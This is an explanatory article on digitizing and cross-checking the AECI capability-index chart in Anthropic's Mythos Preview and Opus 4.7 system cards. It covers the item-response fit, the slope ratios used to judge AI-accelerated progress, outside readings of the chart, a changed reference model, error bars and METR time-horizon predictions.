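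If none of this explains the mismatch, the reader should report both values. Suppose the text of the invented card gives Model B a score of 76.4%, while the chart reads 78.3%. The difference of 1.9 points is about 13 pixel rows, far too large for a misplaced click, and the third tick, the legend, the metric and the edition all check out. The entry could then be:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Model B, read from the chart | 78.3%, U = 0.2 points, page 41 |
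| Model B, quoted in the text | 76.4%, page 12 |
| Edition | 3 March 2026 |
| Checks | Calibration repeated; series, metric and edition confirmed |
| Cause | Unknown |

Averaging the two would give 77.4%, a score that appears nowhere in the card and is probably wrong whichever source is right. Any calculation that uses Model B's score should be done twice, once with each value. If the answer depends on which value is used, the question can't be settled until the developer issues a correction.

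## Anthropic's capability index chart, read and checked

The AECI chart in the Mythos Preview card is a good test of the whole method. Several outsiders tried to recover its unpublished scores, and the next card, which came out nine days later, has enough numbers to check their readings.

### How AECI turns benchmarks into one score

Anthropic starts with a table of about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, and most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own. Many cells are empty because nobody has run every model on every benchmark.

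To get one score per model anyway, Anthropic uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Here the models are the test-takers and the benchmarks are the questions. In a common form of the method, a model with capability C gets the score

p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D. The score is 50% when C equals D, and the constant a sets how quickly it rises with capability.

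Benchmarks near the model's level give the best estimate of C. A small change in C changes the score by a × p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.25a at a score of 50% and only 0.0475a at 95%, so the same error in a benchmark score shifts the estimate of C about five times as far at 95% as at 50%. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its AECI score especially uncertain.

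The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, and changing a can offset any stretching of the scale. The scale is therefore arbitrary until two models are assigned fixed values. Epoch AI's public index lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130.00 and GPT-5 at exactly 150.00, both without uncertainty intervals, so these are evidently the two reference models.

### What the chart shows and why the slopes matter

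The orange dots are Anthropic's frontier models, which scored higher than every earlier Anthropic model. Each model appears once, at its best setting. The error bars come from 100 refits, each using a random 80% of the benchmarks. The chart also has bars for a few benchmarks, which run from the capability level that would score 25% on that benchmark to the level that would score 75%.

The dotted lines are the fits Anthropic used to calculate its slope ratios. Anthropic split the trend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. It also repeated the analysis without certain benchmarks and models, and refitted the index at each past release date using only the data available then.

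Anthropic wants to know whether AI is speeding up its own development. Its policy sets a threshold at AI that compresses two years of progress into one, so a slope ratio near or above 2 needs an explanation. Anthropic accepts that the trend bent upwards but gives four reasons why AI did not cause a doubling:

- Staff told Anthropic that the identifiable gains came from human research, though it keeps the details secret.
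- The slope reflects help from earlier models, not from Mythos Preview itself.
- The fourfold productivity gain that staff reported doesn't speed up research fourfold, because experiments also need compute.
- Early claims of major research contributions by the model shrank when Anthropic followed them up.

The third reason depends on a disputed estimate. Anthropic thinks overall progress would double only if the productivity gain were about 40x, ten times the reported 4x. If a gain of g multiplies progress by g^k, this implies k = 0.19, and the reported gain would speed up progress only 1.3 times. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates a speedup of 1.75 times, which implies k = 0.4. Progress would then double with a productivity gain of less than 6x.

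### The outside readings

A reader who digitizes this chart should first select the orange dots by colour and count them. There should be nine, because in its next card Anthropic counts eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. Refitting the earlier line is then a good test of the readings, since a 1% error in the vertical scale would change a slope of 15.7 points per year by 0.16.

In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecaster estimated two scores by eye, about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. The post also gives the slopes that Anthropic used to calculate two of its ratios but left out of the card's text.

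In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant extracted every value from a plot the post calls "pretty but hard to read" and used the values to predict the results of another test.

According to the forecaster, the writer Ramez Naam used Claude Opus to convert Mythos Preview's score to the public index, and the result was less impressive. The forecaster did not verify the analysis but suspected errors because the score for Claude 3 Opus in Naam's graph did not match its public score, though most other points did match. Claude 3 Opus is one of the oldest and lowest-scoring models on the chart, so an error there could tilt a fitted conversion line. Mythos Preview is at the other end of the chart and scores higher than all the Anthropic models that could be used for the conversion.

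### What the next card confirms

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, and its system card has a new version of the chart. In it, Anthropic fits a line with a slope of about 13.6 points per year to the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 is about 1.0 point above this line and Mythos Preview about 5.8. Anthropic gives Opus 4.7's score as 155.1, with an interval from 152.3 to 159.0.

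These numbers are enough to work out where the other models should be. On 16 April the line is at 155.1 − 1.0 = 154.1. On 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the line is 0.3 points lower, at 153.8, so Mythos Preview's score should be about 159.6. On 5 February, when Opus 4.6 came out, the line is at 151.5.

The forecaster read this second chart by eye too and got about 159 for Mythos Preview and 152 for Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview reading is only 0.6 points below the calculated score. The Opus 4.6 reading is half a point above the line, which is plausible for one of the models Anthropic used to fit it.

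In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi describes Opus 4.7 as "almost exactly on the line". Its 1.0-point gap from the line equals 27 days of progress at the old rate, while Mythos Preview's 5.8-point lead equals about five months. The timing of the Mythos Preview announcement may have affected that lead. Thezvi thinks Anthropic probably evaluated the model after a longer delay than usual, while the forecaster suggests Anthropic may have announced it unusually early in its development. Moving the date by one month in either direction changes the lead by only 1.1 points.

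### Eight points or eleven

The slopes in the forecaster's post reproduce the ratios in the Mythos Preview card:

| Trend split at | Earlier slope, points per year | Later slope, points per year | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.29 |

But the last slope conflicts with the reading by eye. At 67.4 points per year, the index would have risen 11.3 points in the 61 days between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, not the 8 read from the chart. The forecaster noticed the same conflict when measuring progress in months. Eight points took about six months at the old rate, but two months at 4.28 times that rate is 8.6 months of progress. The post's explanation is "Perhaps my eyeballing is off."

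An error of 3.3 points is unlikely, though, because rounding both readings to whole numbers can account for at most one point, and the forecaster's reading of Mythos Preview on the second chart was off by only about half a point.

The conflict could also arise because the later fitted line misses the Opus 4.6 point. If Anthropic forces the two lines to meet, Opus 4.6 could be above the place where they join. It would have to be 3.3 points above to explain the conflict, but on the second chart it is only about half a point above. If Anthropic fits the two lines separately, the later one has only two data points to fit and passes through both, so the gap between the models has to be 11.3 points.

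Third, Anthropic may have plotted a date other than 7 April. At 67.4 points per year, a gain of 8 points takes 43 days, which would put Mythos Preview at about 20 March. Anthropic first made an early version available internally on 24 February, but that date is too early because it allows only 19 days, enough for a gain of 3.5 points.

The slopes for the split at Opus 4.5 also suggest that the date is the problem. Suppose Anthropic fitted the lines separately. The later line then covers Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which came out on days 0, 73 and 134. The average is day 69, so the three are −69, 4 and 65 days from it, and the squares of these distances add up to 9,002. If Opus 4.6 scored x points above Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview another 11.26 above that, the least-squares slope per day is

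[4x + 65(x + 11.26)]/9,002

Setting this equal to 28.8/365 gives x = −0.3. That would mean Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5, so Anthropic would not have counted it as a frontier model. With Mythos Preview placed at 20 March, the same calculation gives x = 1.9, which is at least possible.

A plotted date in the second half of March therefore fits the evidence best, although Anthropic does not give the date in the card. If that is right, the chart shows about six months of progress, not the "over eight months" in the post's title. The forecaster used the right ratio but multiplied it by too long a period.

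### The changed reference model

The two charts have different scales. According to the consultant, Anthropic accidentally set the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 in the Mythos Preview card, instead of the original June version, which has the same name. Anthropic corrected the mistake in the Opus 4.7 card.

The newer version is the better model and scores 134.29 on Epoch AI's public index. The forecaster's readings went down, from 153 to 152 and from 161 to 159. If the mistake had only shifted the scale, correcting it would have raised every score by the gap between the two versions.

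This makes sense if GPT-5 stayed fixed at 150, as it is on the public index. Anthropic would then have stretched the gap between the October version and GPT-5 to 20 points, and correcting the mistake would lower scores above 150 and raise those below it. If the two versions of Sonnet are g points apart on the corrected scale, the mistaken scale is stretched by a factor of 20/(20 − g).

The slope up to Opus 4.6 fell from 15.7 to 13.6 between the cards, a factor of 1.154, which corresponds to g = 2.7. That is within the uncertainty of the public score, whose 90% interval runs from 129.85 to 138.73. A score from the second chart would then translate to the first as

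first score = 150 + 1.154 × (second score − 150)

This turns Mythos Preview's 159.6 into 161.1 and Opus 4.6's 152 into 152.3, compared with the forecaster's readings of 161 and 153 from the first chart. If the explanation is right, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet should be at about 127 on that chart, which anyone who digitizes it can check.

Scores from the two charts should not be subtracted from each other until someone confirms the conversion. For example, subtracting Opus 4.7's 155.1 on the second chart from Mythos Preview's 161 on the first gives a gap of 5.9 points, but the gap within the second chart is about 4.5.

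Slope ratios are safe to compare because shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change them. If the lines meet and Mythos Preview is at 7 April, the numbers in the Opus 4.7 card give a later slope of 13.6 + 5.8 × 365/61 = 48.3 and a ratio of 3.6, well below 4.3. Placing the model at 24 March instead gives 4.3. This again suggests a date in late March, but the evidence is weaker because Anthropic refitted the index in between. A 1.7-point drop in Mythos Preview's lead over the trend in the refit would explain the difference just as well.

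### Reading error and the index's own error

The vertical axis of the second chart runs from 120 to just over 180. A careful reading is accurate to within one pixel, which is 0.12 points if 60 points cover 500 pixels. Opus 4.7's error bar is 6.7 points long, about 56 times that error. Even the forecaster's readings by eye are precise enough to show roughly where a model stands.

The error bars may need to be even longer. Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, but any two refits on 80% of the benchmarks share most of them, so the refits may understate that uncertainty. Simple averages over subsets of this size vary only half as much (√(0.2/0.8)) as averages over entirely new sets of benchmarks would.

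However, part of the error is common to all models and cancels when they are compared. Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.7* lists public scores of 157 for Opus 4.7 and 156 for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's table from September lists 155.93 and 154.98. Both scores are about a point lower in the table, but the gap between the models is almost the same.

The slope ratio is much more sensitive to these errors than the scores are. The old trend rises 13.6 points per year, or 2.3 points in 61 days, so a new model only 2.3 points above the trend doubles the slope. Those 2.3 points are about a third of the length of Opus 4.7's error bar. A one-point error in Mythos Preview's score changes the ratio by 0.44, and a one-pixel error changes it by 0.05.

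Anthropic's rule that only frontier models count also keeps the ratio high. Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, so Anthropic left it out of the fit. With scores of 152 for Opus 4.6 and 159.6 for Mythos Preview, the latter placed at its announcement date, the later line rises by 45 points per year, 3.3 times the old slope. Adding Opus 4.7 to the fit lowers this to 27 points per year, or 2.0 times the old slope. There are good reasons for tracking only the best model, but it means a weaker release can't lower the slope.

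The same uncertainty affects any conversion to the public index. The public score is about 3 points above the AECI score for Opus 4.6 but less than 1 point above it for Opus 4.7. Adding the average difference to Mythos Preview's 159.6 gives about 161.5, while extending a straight line through the two models' scores gives about 157, so Naam's result could have been several points off even if Claude had made no mistakes.

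### Predictions from the extracted values

The consultant used the extracted scores to predict METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Epoch AI had found that its public index predicted the 50% horizon well. The consultant fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against AECI, and the fit explained more than 99% of the variation in the 50% horizon.

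| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7, predicted | 18.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Mythos Preview, predicted | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Early version of Mythos Preview, METR's result | At least 16 hours | 3.1 hours |

The predictions also give an indirect check on the scores. Mythos Preview's predicted 50% horizon is 2.14 times Opus 4.7's, or 1.1 doublings, and their scores differ by about 4.5 points, so one doubling corresponds to about 4.1 points. At that rate, Opus 4.6, which scores 152, should have a horizon of about 11 hours. The forecaster reports that METR measured about 12.

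METR's results for Mythos Preview appear in an update below the forecaster's post. The 95% interval for the 50% horizon is 8.5 to 55 hours, which includes the consultant's prediction of 40.3 hours but would also include many others. The consultant had warned that METR might not be able to measure such a long horizon, because its longest task takes 30 hours. METR gave the same reason for not publishing an exact figure, noting that only 5 of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

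The 80% horizon is a better test because METR has more tasks of that length. The prediction for it was 1.8 times too high. Part of the difference may be because METR tested an early version, and the final model may be better. But the fitted line also gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours, while METR measured 1 hour and 10 minutes, so the predictions were probably already somewhat high. The 80% horizon grew 2.7-fold between the two models, which is 1.4 doublings, not the 1.6 stated in the update.

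The forecaster had predicted a 50% horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview, and much of that number depends on whether the gain was 8 or 11 points. If the horizon doubles every three months, the old trend of 15.7 points per year works out to 3.9 points per doubling. Starting from 12 hours, a gain of 11.3 points gives a horizon of about 87 hours, and a gain of 8 gives about 49. Only the 49-hour figure is inside METR's interval.

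### What later cards add

Later cards make some of this checking easier. A reader of the Opus 5 card can calibrate on the axis labels and use the scores Anthropic quotes in the card for the agreement test. Recalculating the trend before Mythos Preview still requires measuring the older models' points.
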